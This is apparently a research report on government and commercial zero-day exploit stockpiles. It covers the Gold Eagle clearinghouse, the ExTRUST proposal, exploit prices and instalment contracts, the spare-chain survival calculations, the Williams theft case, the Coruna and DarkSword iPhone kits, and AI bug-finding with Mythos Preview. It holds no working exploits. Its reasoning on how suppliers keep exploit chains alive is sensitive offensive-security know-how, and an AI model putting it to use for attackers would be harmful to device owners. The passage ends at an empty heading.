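The US government's main new measure concerns flaws that other people find. On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of vulnerabilities, checks them and helps get the most dangerous ones fixed. According to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the clearinghouse carries out section 2(d) of an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The Treasury leads the work, together with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The White House (2026) said in its launch announcement that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports.

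In August, CISA and the Treasury added software that screens incoming reports and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Reports that pass go into VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's existing system for coordinating disclosure. Companies take part voluntarily, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse does not order anyone to fix a flaw. When the clearinghouse opened, the legal protections for companies that share such information were due to expire on 30 September 2026.

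Several experts told Cybersecurity Dive they doubted its value. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, thought the private sector was already doing the job and the government should instead rebuild CISA after the administration's cuts. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said the Treasury lacks the trust that CISA and Carnegie Mellon's coordinators have built with researchers over decades. She also thought the coordinators had too few analysts, so reports might wait weeks or months. Dan Lorenc of the software security firm Chainguard expected most people who find flaws to keep reporting them directly to the software's makers.

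Supporters think the number of flaws makes some central coordination necessary. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the federal government can keep pace only if its agencies set priorities together. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, also calls for the executive branch to act as a clearinghouse. The critics saw some use for a clearinghouse too. Lorenc thought the government could play an important part by telling people about a flaw and how to respond, and Moussouris thought that checking reports and removing duplicates would be valuable if the clearinghouse did it well.

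Moussouris's most serious worry was theft. A database of unpatched flaws is useful to any attacker who can copy it, even if its owner collected them only to get them fixed. Jay Gazlay, a CISA official, said in October that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. If it took in 200,000 genuine flaws a year and each stayed open for 100 days, the database would contain about 55,000 unpatched flaws at any time. Gazlay also said that most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored, so only a small share might interest a thief. Even 1% would be about 550 flaws, far more than Healey thought the US government held in 2016.

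The executive order has the Treasury consult the NSA's director about the clearinghouse, and the NSA runs the VEP's secretariat and also uses exploits itself. This does not show that the NSA takes flaws from Gold Eagle for its own use. Still, American officials have criticised China for passing companies' reports to its intelligence service. Companies might share more with Gold Eagle if the government publicly ruled out offensive use of their reports. Without that assurance, a cautious company can report to the maker instead.

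### ExTRUST: removing the flaws that rivals share

The VEP and Gold Eagle both depend on decisions by one government. In *EXTRUST*, Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) propose a system that would let several rival states compare their stockpiles, find the flaws that more than one of them holds, and consider disclosing those. They reason that a state gains little by keeping a flaw that a rival also knows, because the rival may already have protected itself and the state's own computers are exposed.

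The difficulty is finding the shared flaws without revealing the others. If state A holds flaws 1, 2 and 3 and state B holds 3, 4 and 5, both should learn only that they share flaw 3. Simply publishing a scrambled code for each flaw's description could reveal the others. The same description must always produce the same code so that the states can find matches, so a rival could scramble millions of likely descriptions and look for the resulting codes in the published list.

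ExTRUST instead uses multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography that lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Each party enters its data in a disguised form that is meaningless on its own, and the calculation reveals only whether two entries match. Reinhold and colleagues designed the system for states that do not trust each other at all, and assume that every participant except one may cheat. It has no central operator, and any state can run a check without asking the others. Reinhold and colleagues rejected a faster method that relies on secure computer chips, because states would have to trust the country that makes the chips.

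The states must also describe the same flaw in exactly the same way. Reinhold and colleagues combine the type of weakness, the product and version, and the name of the faulty function into one description. For the Heron flaw, this might be a missing input check, Heron version 8, and the function that draws picture previews. They acknowledge that two different flaws can still end up with the same description, which causes a false match, and that two states may describe one flaw differently, which causes the system to miss a real match.

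Even a perfect system would remove only the flaws that stockpiles have in common, and nobody knows how many there are. If two states each held 50 flaws and shared five of them, they would have 95 different flaws between them, and disclosing the shared five would leave 90.

States have several reasons to stay out. When there is a match, each state learns that its rival can attack through the same flaw. Each then has a reason to use its exploit before the other discloses the flaw. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the match sharply lowers persistence, and with it the stakes at which use becomes worthwhile. The system could therefore set off the attacks it is meant to prevent, unless the states had agreed beforehand to disclose every match immediately.

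A state could also guess by submitting a description for every function in an important program. A match would show it where to look for a flaw it had never found. Reinhold and colleagues require protection against brute-force attacks and floods of entries, but the system compares descriptions without testing whether the sender has a working exploit. Limits on the number of entries would slow guessing, but a patient state could concentrate on the few functions that matter most.

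A state would also be free to submit only its old exploits and leave out the ones it valued most, and the other states could not tell. Inspectors could not verify a stockpile by counting, as they can with missiles, because they cannot confirm that a state has no further copy of a file. The most willing participants would probably be allies who already share some intelligence, and they could compare many of the flaws they hold without such an elaborate system.

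## Prices, contracts and spare exploits in the commercial market

Governments buy many of their exploits from private companies, and the terms of sale determine who loses money when an exploit stops working. Sellers rarely discuss these terms in public, but Mark Dowd described the trade in a podcast interview, Security Cryptography Whatever's *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (2024). Dowd founded Azimuth Security, an exploit developer that is now part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, and later started another, Vigilant Labs. He knows the market well but has an interest in how people see it.

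### What sets the price

Buyers want a result, such as the messages on a particular phone, so the price depends first on the target. An exploit for an app that is popular in one region may be valuable to an intelligence service working there and worth nothing to a police force elsewhere. An exploit that arrives as a message and needs no action from the owner is also worth much more than one that works through a web browser, because the attacker does not have to lure anyone to a website. It is worth less if the message must come from one of the owner's trusted contacts.

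Making an exploit reliable takes the most work. Dowd says that exploits published by researchers often work only on the few phones the researchers tested. Raising the success rate from 70% to more than 95%, on many kinds of phone, can take longer than all the earlier work. A failed attempt may freeze the phone or crash an app, and the owner may then have the phone examined. Dowd's example is Stagefright, a group of flaws found in most Android phones in 2015. As he recalls, one published attack needed about 2,000 messages and worked only on some phones, although commentators assumed the flaws were worth a fortune.

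A buyer may also pay for exclusivity. Dowd says that sellers used to sell the same exploit to many agencies, sometimes several in the same country, because agencies hide their methods even from friendly ones. Buyers tolerated this while exploits were cheap and lasted for years, but they object more now because a careless customer can expose an exploit that others have paid for. Suppose an exploit has an 86.5% chance of surviving each year, RAND's average, and each buyer adds a 5% yearly chance of exposing it. Its life expectancy is then 5.1 years with an exclusive buyer, about twice the 2.5 years it would have with five buyers.

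Phone makers keep adding layers of protection, so attackers need longer chains of exploits, which have shorter expected lives and therefore cost more per year of use. At RAND's average of 6.9 years for one exploit, a chain of four lasts about 1.7 years. If each sold for $1 million, the single exploit would cost its buyer about $145,000 per year of expected use and the chain about $580,000. Dowd also thinks that defenders now catch more exploits in use than they did ten years ago, which would shorten both lifetimes.

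Some buyers respond by settling for less access, since an agency that needs one file may not need full control of the phone. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review of zero-days (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack on Samsung phones in which a single flaw exposed every picture and video.

### List prices and sale prices

The most recent prices from actual contracts come from a criminal case. Between 2022 and 2025, a Russian broker agreed to pay up to $4 million for eight stolen exploit components, an average of at most $500,000 each. The best-known list price, from the broker Zerodium, is older. By April 2023, when Dowd criticised it at a conference, Zerodium was advertising up to $2.5 million for a chain that takes full control of an Android phone and survives a restart. Ablon and Bogart's range of $50,000 to $100,000 for most government purchases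 dates from 2017. These figures don't show a trend, because the first is for individual components, the second is for a whole chain and the third is for a mixture of products.

Dowd objected that the words "up to" in Zerodium's price list hide most of what matters. The top price is for an exploit that works silently and reliably on almost every Android phone, and few exploits that brokers see meet that standard. A buyer will ask which makes of phone the exploit works on, whether the attacker can identify the phone before attacking, and what happens if the attacker guesses wrong. Depending on the answers, a multi-million-dollar chain can be useless to many customers. Advertising a high maximum also costs the broker little and may attract sellers whose work is worth much less.

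Dowd has predicted since about 2018 that full chains would eventually cost $10 million or more, and that smaller agencies would have to share access, find more money or use second-rate tools. This is a seller's forecast, and the contracts that could confirm it are secret.

Comparing list prices for exploits with bug bounties can be misleading. A software maker may pay for a flaw that nobody has turned into a reliable exploit, and the finder usually gets the money whatever happens afterwards. A government buyer may reject the same flaw, or agree to pay more, but in installments.

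### Who pays when an exploit stops working early

One of the podcast's hosts, citing an earlier conference talk, said that buyers often pay in instalments and stop if a patch closes the flaw. But Dowd said that this depends on what the seller and buyer agree.

Suppose a company sells a four-link chain for $1 million, with a quarter due on delivery and the rest after three, six and nine months. If each link has a 0.865 chance of surviving a year, the four-link chain has the same chance of surviving any three months. The seller's expected income is:

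$250,000 × (1 + 0.865 + 0.865² + 0.865³) = $815,000

The seller has a 65% chance of receiving all four payments and would have to ask for about $1.23 million to earn $1 million on average. Part of a high contract price may therefore compensate for payments that never arrive.

With a single payment up front, the buyer bears the whole loss if the flaw is patched early. Instalments shift some of that loss to the seller, who then depends on the buyer's behaviour. A buyer who uses the exploit carelessly may cause the flaw to be discovered and patched, and then owe nothing more. The seller could ask for full payment in that case, but would struggle to prove the buyer was at fault, because a patch seldom reveals how the software's maker learned of the flaw. But unlike a single payment, instalments give the seller a reason to keep the flaw secret and the exploit working.

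Many contracts also cover repairs after a software update breaks an exploit. According to Dowd, some sellers leave repairs to the customer, while others provide them for a fixed period. Sellers who provide repairs would normally have to get around a small defensive change, but not an entirely new layer of protection.

Under a subscription, the customer pays for continued access to a program such as Chrome, through whichever flaw works at the time. The supplier bears most of the risk of a patch, because it must replace the patched exploit at its own expense. If it has no replacement ready, its customers lose access.

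### Why suppliers keep spares

Some suppliers sell only single components, which the customer combines into a chain. Others sell whole chains, and if one component stops working, they have no working product until they replace it.

If each link has a 0.865 probability of surviving the year, a four-link chain survives with probability 0.865⁴, or 0.56. If the supplier has two such chains that fail independently, both fail with probability 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.19, so at least one survives with probability 0.81.

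The benefit is smaller if the chains share a link, for instance the exploit that takes over the core of the phone's operating system. The shared link must survive, and so must the other three links of at least one chain:

0.865 × [1 − (1 − 0.865³)²] = 0.76

| Links that the two chains share | Chance that at least one chain survives the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 |
| One | 0.76 |
| Two | 0.70 |
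| Three | 0.64 |
| All four, so there is no spare | 0.56 |

Sharing one link removes only about a fifth of the spare chain's benefit, and the supplier needs one fewer exploit. But the chance of success then cannot exceed 0.865, however many spares the supplier has for the other links. Suppliers are most likely to share the link that is hardest to find, which is also the one they would take longest to replace.

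Eight exploits would help more if they were interchangeable than if they formed two separate chains. If a supplier had two exploits for each of the four positions and could combine them freely, the chance of having a working chain after a year would be (1 − 0.135²)⁴, or 0.93. But Dowd says that exploits are fragile and that fitting two together often takes a great deal of engineering. The chance for a real collection would therefore probably be between 0.81 and 0.93.

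Suppliers can also replace exploits they lose during the year. RAND estimates that finding and building an exploit takes 37 working days. At that rate, the second chain has about an 8% chance of failing before the first is working again. If the replacement takes six months, which is plausible for a well-defended phone, the chance is 25%.

These figures assume that links fail separately, but they often fail together. Dowd explained in the Security Cryptography Whatever interview that developers settle on the best method for one step of an attack and use it in most of their exploits. If a software maker blocks that method, 20 exploits can stop working on the same day, even though all 20 flaws remain unpatched. With a 10% yearly chance of such a change, the two chains' 0.81 would fall to 0.73, and more spares built with the same method could not raise it above 0.90.

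Dowd also argued that exploits take too much upkeep for agencies to hoard them. He dismissed the idea that the NSA might have 50 for Chrome, because each would need testing and perhaps rebuilding whenever Chrome changed. This is a fair correction to the estimate that one developer could maintain a stockpile of 50, which left out upkeep. It is a weaker argument against keeping flaws that nobody has yet turned into finished exploits, because those take little work to store, although they take longer to put into use.

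### NSO Group and the exploits inside Coruna

The Israeli company NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, is the usual example of a supplier with spares. The Atlantic Council writes that NSO reportedly kept several zero-day exploits and switched between them as software makers released patches. This matches what a subscription business would need. However, the account is second-hand and does not give the number of spares or how long each lasted.

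Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) gives more detailed evidence from a kit of 23 iPhone exploits by unknown developers. The exploits form five full chains and attack iPhones running iOS 13.0 (released in September 2019) through 17.2.1 (December 2023). Five of the exploits perform the same first step, getting into the iPhone's web browser engine.

| Exploit's internal name | iOS versions it attacks | Version with the fix |
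|---|---|---|
| Buffout | 13.0 to 15.1.1 | 15.2 |
| Jacurutu | 15.2 to 15.5 | 15.6 |
| Bluebird | 15.6 to 16.1.2 | 16.2 |
| Terrorbird | 16.2 to 16.5.1 | 16.6 |
| Cassowary | 16.6 to 17.2.1 | 17.3 |

Each exploit is used from the version in which Apple fixed the flaw that the previous exploit relied on. A supplier that replaced each exploit when it stopped working would produce this pattern. But the developers may have added some of the older exploits later, to reach phones whose owners had not updated. Some of the newer exploits might also work on older versions, in which case the developers perhaps used older exploits where they could to avoid exposing the newer ones.

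If the developers used the five one after another, they lost a first link about every ten months. At RAND's average rate, a link would fail less than once in the period of more than four years. The yearly survival probability of 0.865 per link may therefore be too high for iPhones. If it were 0.7, a four-link chain would survive the year with probability 0.24, and the probability that at least one of two independent chains survived would be only 0.42.

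### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

A supplier with spare exploits and contracts can still be robbed by its own staff. On 29 October 2025 Peter Williams, an Australian who had been general manager of an American defence contractor, pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, from about 2022 to 2025 he used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components that the company had meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. Williams sold them to a Russian broker that publicly offers exploits to customers including the Russian government.

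The prosecutors did not name the employer, but Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026) and CyberScoop identify it as Trenchant, the L3Harris division that develops such tools.

On 24 February 2026 a federal judge in Washington sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. The judge also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house, watches and jewellery. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* gives the price of the exploits as up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. On the same day as the sentencing, the US Treasury and State Department took action against a Russian broker, and CyberScoop reports that the Treasury sanctioned the broker that had bought the exploits.

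Williams signed several contracts with the broker. Each provided for an initial payment and further payments for continuing support, much like the arrangements Dowd describes among legal sellers. The support payments gave Williams a reason to stay in his job, where he could see changes to the tools he had sold. But he risked losing those payments if the broker stopped paying, since he had no realistic way to sue. The $4 million was a maximum, and the Justice Department has not said in its announcements how much of it he received.

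Williams admitted that his employer lost $35 million, almost nine times the most he could have earned. The announcements don't include the company's calculation of the loss, which might cover development costs, lost sales or the cost of replacing the tools. A large gap would be unsurprising however the loss was calculated, because a thief has no development costs to recover and few safe buyers. The $35 million also doesn't cover harm to people whose devices the broker's customers attacked. Prosecutors said the tools had probably been used against many victims, but they didn't identify any.

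A company can also lose an exploit when someone publishes it. In July 2026 Magnet Forensics, a Canadian company that sells phone-unlocking tools to police and other customers, sued a former contractor and a rival called Paradigm Shift Technology. Magnet alleges that the contractor had worked for months on a flaw in two iPhone chips and then took part in research that Paradigm Shift published in June, according to the Ukrainian news report *Фірма, що займається хакерством iPhone, звинувачує колишнього працівника за крадіжку секретів* (Сизов, 2026). Magnet says the publication alerted Apple and made the flaw less valuable to Magnet's customers. Though these are only allegations, they show that a supplier may treat a flaw's secrecy as property but have little control over what former staff remember.

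### How Coruna and DarkSword reached other users

Google's researchers first captured parts of Coruna in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it against selected targets. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group was using the same kit on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year a criminal group operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites, where the kit attacked vulnerable iPhones from any country and searched them for cryptocurrency wallets.

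Google Threat Intelligence Group says it is unclear how Coruna passed between these users, but sees signs of an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. By then the exploits were no longer zero-days. Apple had fixed the newest browser flaw in the kit on 22 January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw anyone use the kit. Coruna could not infect an up-to-date iPhone during this period, but it was still useful to three very different users, so a patch does not reduce an exploit's price to zero.

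The criminals' mass use of the kit also fits Axelrod and Iliev's prediction for thieves who gain about the same each time, since each week they waited, more of their potential victims would have updated their phones.

DarkSword, a newer kit, spread while some of its exploits were still zero-days. It combines six flaws to attack iOS 18.4 to 18.7. The Hacker News' *DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit Uses 6 Flaws, 3 Zero-Days* (2026) reports that attackers used three of them before Apple had a patch. In November 2025 one group used the kit against people in Saudi Arabia, through a website that imitated Snapchat. According to Help Net Security's *DarkSword* (2026), customers of the Turkish surveillance company PARS Defense used it in Turkey and Malaysia, and the Russian group that had used Coruna used it against Ukrainians. Apple fixed the six flaws between July 2025 and February 2026. Two were in the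 same part of the browser, and Apple fixed one in July and the other in December, which would fit a supplier replacing an exploit that the first patch had blocked.

A buyer who thought an exploit was exclusive has a problem if other groups have it too, because their actions can expose it. The security company Lookout found DarkSword while investigating websites connected to the Russian group, and PARS Defense's customers had no control over that group's behavior.

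Both kits were still in use in November 2026. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes a criminal operation that bought online advertisements and sent people who tapped them to pages that attacked their iPhones. Between May and November, Roshan and Stein linked it to more than 480 advertising domains and targets in over 47 countries. Its software checked each phone's version of iOS and chose among four kits. A comment in the code described one of them, SilkPath, as filling the gap after Coruna. Another, GhostWave, was for phones already patched against DarkSword. Important files for SilkPath and GhostWave were missing from the leaked code, so the criminals may not have had all the coverage they planned. The server also recorded which advertising channel had led to each stolen wallet.

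### How firm the link to a contractor is

The mobile security company iVerify thinks the iOS exploit kit Coruna may have begun as an American government tool. iVerify found that the kit resembles earlier frameworks from groups affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026). PC Gamer's *iOS exploit kit Coruna may have begun life* quotes iVerify as claiming only "some evidence" that the kit is a leaked government framework.

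Google's findings are compatible with this. The exploits have extensive notes in native English, and two of them use flaws that also appeared in Operation Triangulation, a hacking campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky exposed in 2023. Russia blamed the NSA for it, and the United States has neither confirmed nor denied the accusation. But two developers can use the same flaw, especially after it becomes public, and people in many countries write good English.

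Some commentators have gone further and connected the kit to Williams. The notes for the podcast episode *Mark Dowd on AI hacking, exploit chains, zero-day sales* (Security Conversations, 2026) link to an item whose title mentions Williams, Trenchant and a leaked iOS exploit framework. The dates are consistent with this, since Williams was selling to a Russian broker from 2022 and a suspected Russian group had Coruna by the summer of 2025. However, the Justice Department's announcements do not mention Coruna or identify the products that the eight components attacked. A sale to a Russian broker also does not by itself explain how a surveillance company's customer had the kit some months before the Russian group was seen with it.

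Coruna therefore plausibly originated in the United States. It may have passed through Williams, but this is unproven. DarkSword's documented commercial connection is its use by customers of PARS Defense. This does not show who wrote the kit, because the company could have bought it from someone else.

### Who uses the zero-days that Google detects

Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days from 2025, which are broken down below. The counts of firm attributions come from Computer Weekly, and the counts that include probable cases come from The Record and Google's review.

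| User | Firm attributions | Including probable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance vendors and their customers | 15 | 18 |
| State espionage groups | 12, of which 7 Chinese | 15, of which at least 10 Chinese |
| Financially motivated groups | Not separately reported | 9 |

Charrier and colleagues found that the number of zero-days used by particular states and by criminals changes a lot from year to year. Chinese groups used 12 in 2023, five in 2024 and at least 10 in 2025. North Korean groups used five in 2024 and none that Google could identify in 2025. Financially motivated groups used 10 in 2023, five in 2024 and nine in 2025. The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021, peaking in 2023.

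The vendors' lead over states, 18 zero-days to 15, is small compared with the 48 that Google could not attribute to anyone. It may also partly reflect how many flaws vendors need for each attack. Vendors concentrate on phones and browsers, where one attack can require a chain of three or more flaws. Google says that such chains raised its count of mobile zero-days, from nine in 2024 to 15 in 2025. State groups more often attack company equipment such as routers and security appliances, where a single flaw can be enough, so the vendors' zero-days could represent fewer separate attacks than the states'.

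Apple had patched the flaws behind all of Coruna's browser exploits before 2025, so none of them are among the 90 zero-days counted for that year, even though a criminal group was using them against iPhone owners around the world.

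## What AI bug-finding did to exploit lifetimes in 2026

RAND's figure of 6.9 years for the life of a stored exploit dates from when people did nearly all the searching for flaws, with help from automatic testing tools. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could search large programs for flaws on its own. Stored exploits should fail sooner if such models find the same flaws and software makers fix them. By November people were clearly reporting far more flaws than before, but it was much less clear how many of those flaws had been in anyone's stockpile.

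### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Mythos Preview could both find and exploit zero-days. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave selected makers of widely used software access through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their products before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, almost all without human help.

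One of these had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic said the search that found it cost about $20,000 and also found several dozen other issues. If there were 36 in all, each cost about $560. RAND's figures imply that finding one flaw by hand takes about $17,000 of labour. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because RAND's figure is for flaws worth exploiting. The OpenBSD flaw looks more likely to crash a machine than to give an attacker control of it, based on the description in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026).

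Lbath and colleagues, citing Anthropic's own update, report that independent firms assessed 1,752 of the model's findings and confirmed 90.6% of them. That is a high share for code that experts had examined for years, but it doesn't show how many flaws the model missed.

According to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished, the model found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April alone. At a meeting in May, a Microsoft manager said that the model had lived up to Anthropic's claims and that engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up with it.

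Some open-source maintainers had more doubts. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, complained in 2025 that most of the AI-written reports he received were invalid. By October 2026 he was receiving many good ones, but the flaws were still mostly of low or medium severity. Skilled people had already spent years searching curl for flaws, so his experience may not apply to less careful projects.

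### Reported flaws that nobody has fixed

An exploit keeps working after someone reports the bug, until the software's maker acts on the report. Lbath and colleagues collected the results of several programmes that report bugs to outside maintainers.

| Programme | Flaws reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep, a small number of selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
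| Patch the Planet, run by the security firm Trail of Bits | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly to maintainers | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

By early November, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had sent them. That share will probably rise, since many of the reports were recent. Fix rates have been low before. Between 2019 and 2023, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, fixed only 26% of the reports from one automatic testing system within 90 days.

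Companies that search their own code do much better. Mozilla, Microsoft and Google's Chrome team each released many times more fixes than before. A secret exploit for Chrome or Windows is therefore much more likely to be patched than one for a small library maintained by volunteers. The library exploit may even keep working after someone reports the flaw, though by then several other people know about it.

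### What changed in the public records

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Between January and August, monthly disclosures more than doubled, while the number of exploited zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month. The rise in exploited zero-days compares only two months and could easily be chance. At the higher rate, a full year would bring 132 exploited zero-days, well above the 90 that Google counted in 2025 and more than in any year since 2021.

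Exploitation grew by about 38% and disclosure by 113%, so attackers probably did not already have most of the newly published flaws, or at least had not been caught using them. In Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says there are probably many more AI-found zero-days for each one that Google can trace. This is an experienced analyst's judgement and is not based on a count.

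The most thorough measurements come from a two-part review by Lbath and colleagues. The first part rates what AI systems have demonstrated, based on about 53,000 sources. AI agents did most of the reading and scoring, and two of the researchers checked every result in the final version. The second part uses ordinary statistics on about 304,000 vulnerability records published between 2018 and October 2026, along with data on fixes and attacks. It is more relevant to exploit lifetimes and relies less on the judgement of AI agents. Neither part has been peer reviewed yet.

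The number of published vulnerability records more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, and the monthly count was still rising in October. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. Severe flaws that were at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Stockpilers would once have thought these old flaws safe to keep, because many human searches had already missed them.

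It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 list an AI system as the finder, and most list no tool. Outside the Linux kernel, the age of the flaw is known for only 2% to 3% of records. Most of the increase in old flaws was also in line with the general rise in reports.

Lbath and colleagues found no clear change in how quickly makers fix flaws. But none of the Zero Day Initiative advisories behind this result credit an AI system, so the result mainly shows that human reports have not yet had to wait longer. In the latest six weeks of data, the median time to a fix was 148 days, the highest in the series. This may be an early sign of strain, but it rests on only 28 cases. Chrome's median time to a fix was 16 to 26 days for reports that credit an AI system, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general in 2026.

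They also found no clear change in how soon attacks follow publication. For flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days, the median delay has been two to five days every year since 2022. By contrast, IT Brief New Zealand reports that the average delay measured by a project called Zero Day Clock fell from almost two months in 2024 to 21.5 days in 2025 and to minus eight hours by July 2026. The negative figure means that, on average, attacks came before disclosure.

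Part of this fall is probably an illusion. By July 2026, late attacks had had about two years to raise the average for flaws published in 2024, but only weeks for flaws published in June. The most recent year will therefore always look fast. Lbath and colleagues avoid this by giving every flaw the same 90 days, which makes comparisons between years fairer but leaves out slower attacks.

Their data also allow a weak test of the timing model. If holders had started to fear losing their exploits, they should have used more of them before publication. The share of CISA's listed flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication stayed between 24% and 30%, with no trend. There is no sign of a rush, but it may be too early to see one. According to The Next Web, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck warned that evidence of exploitation often appears long after disclosure.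 He also noted that the main AI bug-hunting programmes began only in April and May.

### Whether different AI systems find the same flaws

How long an exploit lasts depends on whether other people's AI systems would find the flaw it relies on. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HoF-Bench* with 95 published flaws from eight open-source projects. Their employer, the security company AISLE, had found all of them with its system. They asked ten small or inexpensive models to find the flaws again, with four attempts each. A finding counted only if it identified the same faulty code, cause, attack conditions and effect.

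The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws in four attempts, and all ten models together found 84 when they had a short briefing on the code. One attempt by each of the top four models found 68 on average, so using different models helped more than rerunning the best one. Single attempts were unreliable, finding only about two thirds of what the same model found in four.

With the briefing, every model found 21 of the flaws, and none found 11 others. If each model had an independent 54% chance of finding each flaw (the average rate), the expected number of flaws in each group would be less than one. The models therefore tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. The programming language also made a large difference.

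| Language | Flaws | Found by the median model | Found by the best model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

The JavaScript and PHP flaws were mostly in web applications, while the C flaws were in basic software such as encryption libraries. Intelligence services and spyware vendors often need flaws like the C ones, which are harder for these models to rediscover.

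Because AI finds the easy flaws first, a stockpile shrinks more slowly over time. Suppose a holder has 20 exploits, ten with a 70% chance of failing each year and ten with a 10% chance. The holder loses eight in the first year, or 40%, but only three of the remaining 12 in the second, or 25%. An exploit that survives a year of AI searches is more likely to rely on a hard-to-find flaw, but the holder can't be sure, because next year's models may find flaws that all of this year's missed.

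The experiment could overstate or understate how easily AI rediscovers secret flaws. Simecek and colleagues told the models which files to examine and used only flaws that an AI system had already found. Both choices make rediscovery look easier than it would be for a random secret flaw. But they did not test the most capable models. Some models may have seen the published flaws in their training data, and nobody checked the automated scoring by hand.

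David and Gervais ran a harder test, on six flaws that public evidence links to Mythos Preview. They gave each of three models three attempts per flaw and told it which files to examine. Only six of the 54 attempts succeeded, and no model found the OpenBSD flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accounted for five of the six successes. David and Gervais call the second model Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they give belongs to a model from May 2025, so this result may be weak evidence about newer systems.

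A capable model can therefore find flaws that other models still miss, so whoever has it first gains a temporary advantage, which may be short. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. In a test by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM-5.3 built complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

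### What a shorter life does to an exploit's value

In Axelrod and Iliev's timing model, AI bug-finding lowers the persistence of unused exploits. Their published table shows the effect in the die example, with stealth at half of persistence. When persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the value of an exploit falls from 6.52 to 4.52, and the best threshold for using it falls from 3 to 2. The yearly chance of losing an unused exploit is five times as high, but the exploit's value drops by only 31%, because the holder makes up for part of the loss by acting sooner and because the gain from using the exploit today does not depend on whether it would survive until next year.

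The threshold is still 2, but the break-even stakes are only 1.02, so a holder who also used the exploit on a roll of 1 would lose almost nothing.

Nobody has measured persistence in 2026, but RAND's loss rate and the growth in reports allow a rough guess. The calculation below uses the same die and assumes that the risk to a stored exploit grows in proportion to the number of reports.

| Growth in the risk of loss | Persistence | Half-life | Best threshold | Value |
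|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RAND's average) | 0.87 | 4.8 years | 3 | 6.24 |
| 2.3 times, as for all published flaws | 0.72 | 2.1 years | 2 | 5.34 |
| 6 times, the low figure for old, severe flaws | 0.42 | 10 months | 1 | 4.31 |
| 11 times, the high figure for old, severe flaws | 0.20 | 5 months | 1 | 3.85 |

The last two rows probably overstate the risk to holders. Many of the new reports have not led to a fix, and stockpiled flaws may be harder to find than the ones people are reporting. For products such as Chrome, whose makers now search their own code intensively, the risk could still have grown severalfold.

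States that save exploits for a crisis have more to lose than the ordinary die suggests. With the more extreme die, where five faces are worth 1 and one is worth 100, waiting for the 100 is still the best policy when persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.5. But the exploit's value drops from 65 to 28, and the chance that it fails before the holder uses it rises from 33% to 71%. A state that wanted one working exploit for a future war would have to keep more spares or keep replacing what it had.

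Criminals have less to lose, since they rarely wait to use an exploit. In May 2026 Google described a criminal group that had a zero-day exploit, probably built with AI, for a popular system administration tool and planned to use it against many targets at once. Google warned the tool's maker before the attack began. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), Hultquist said that extortion reveals the attack to its victims, so criminals can't easily keep using a zero-day for long and their best option is to use it rapidly. This matches the model's result for low stealth and steady stakes.

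### Cheaper replacements

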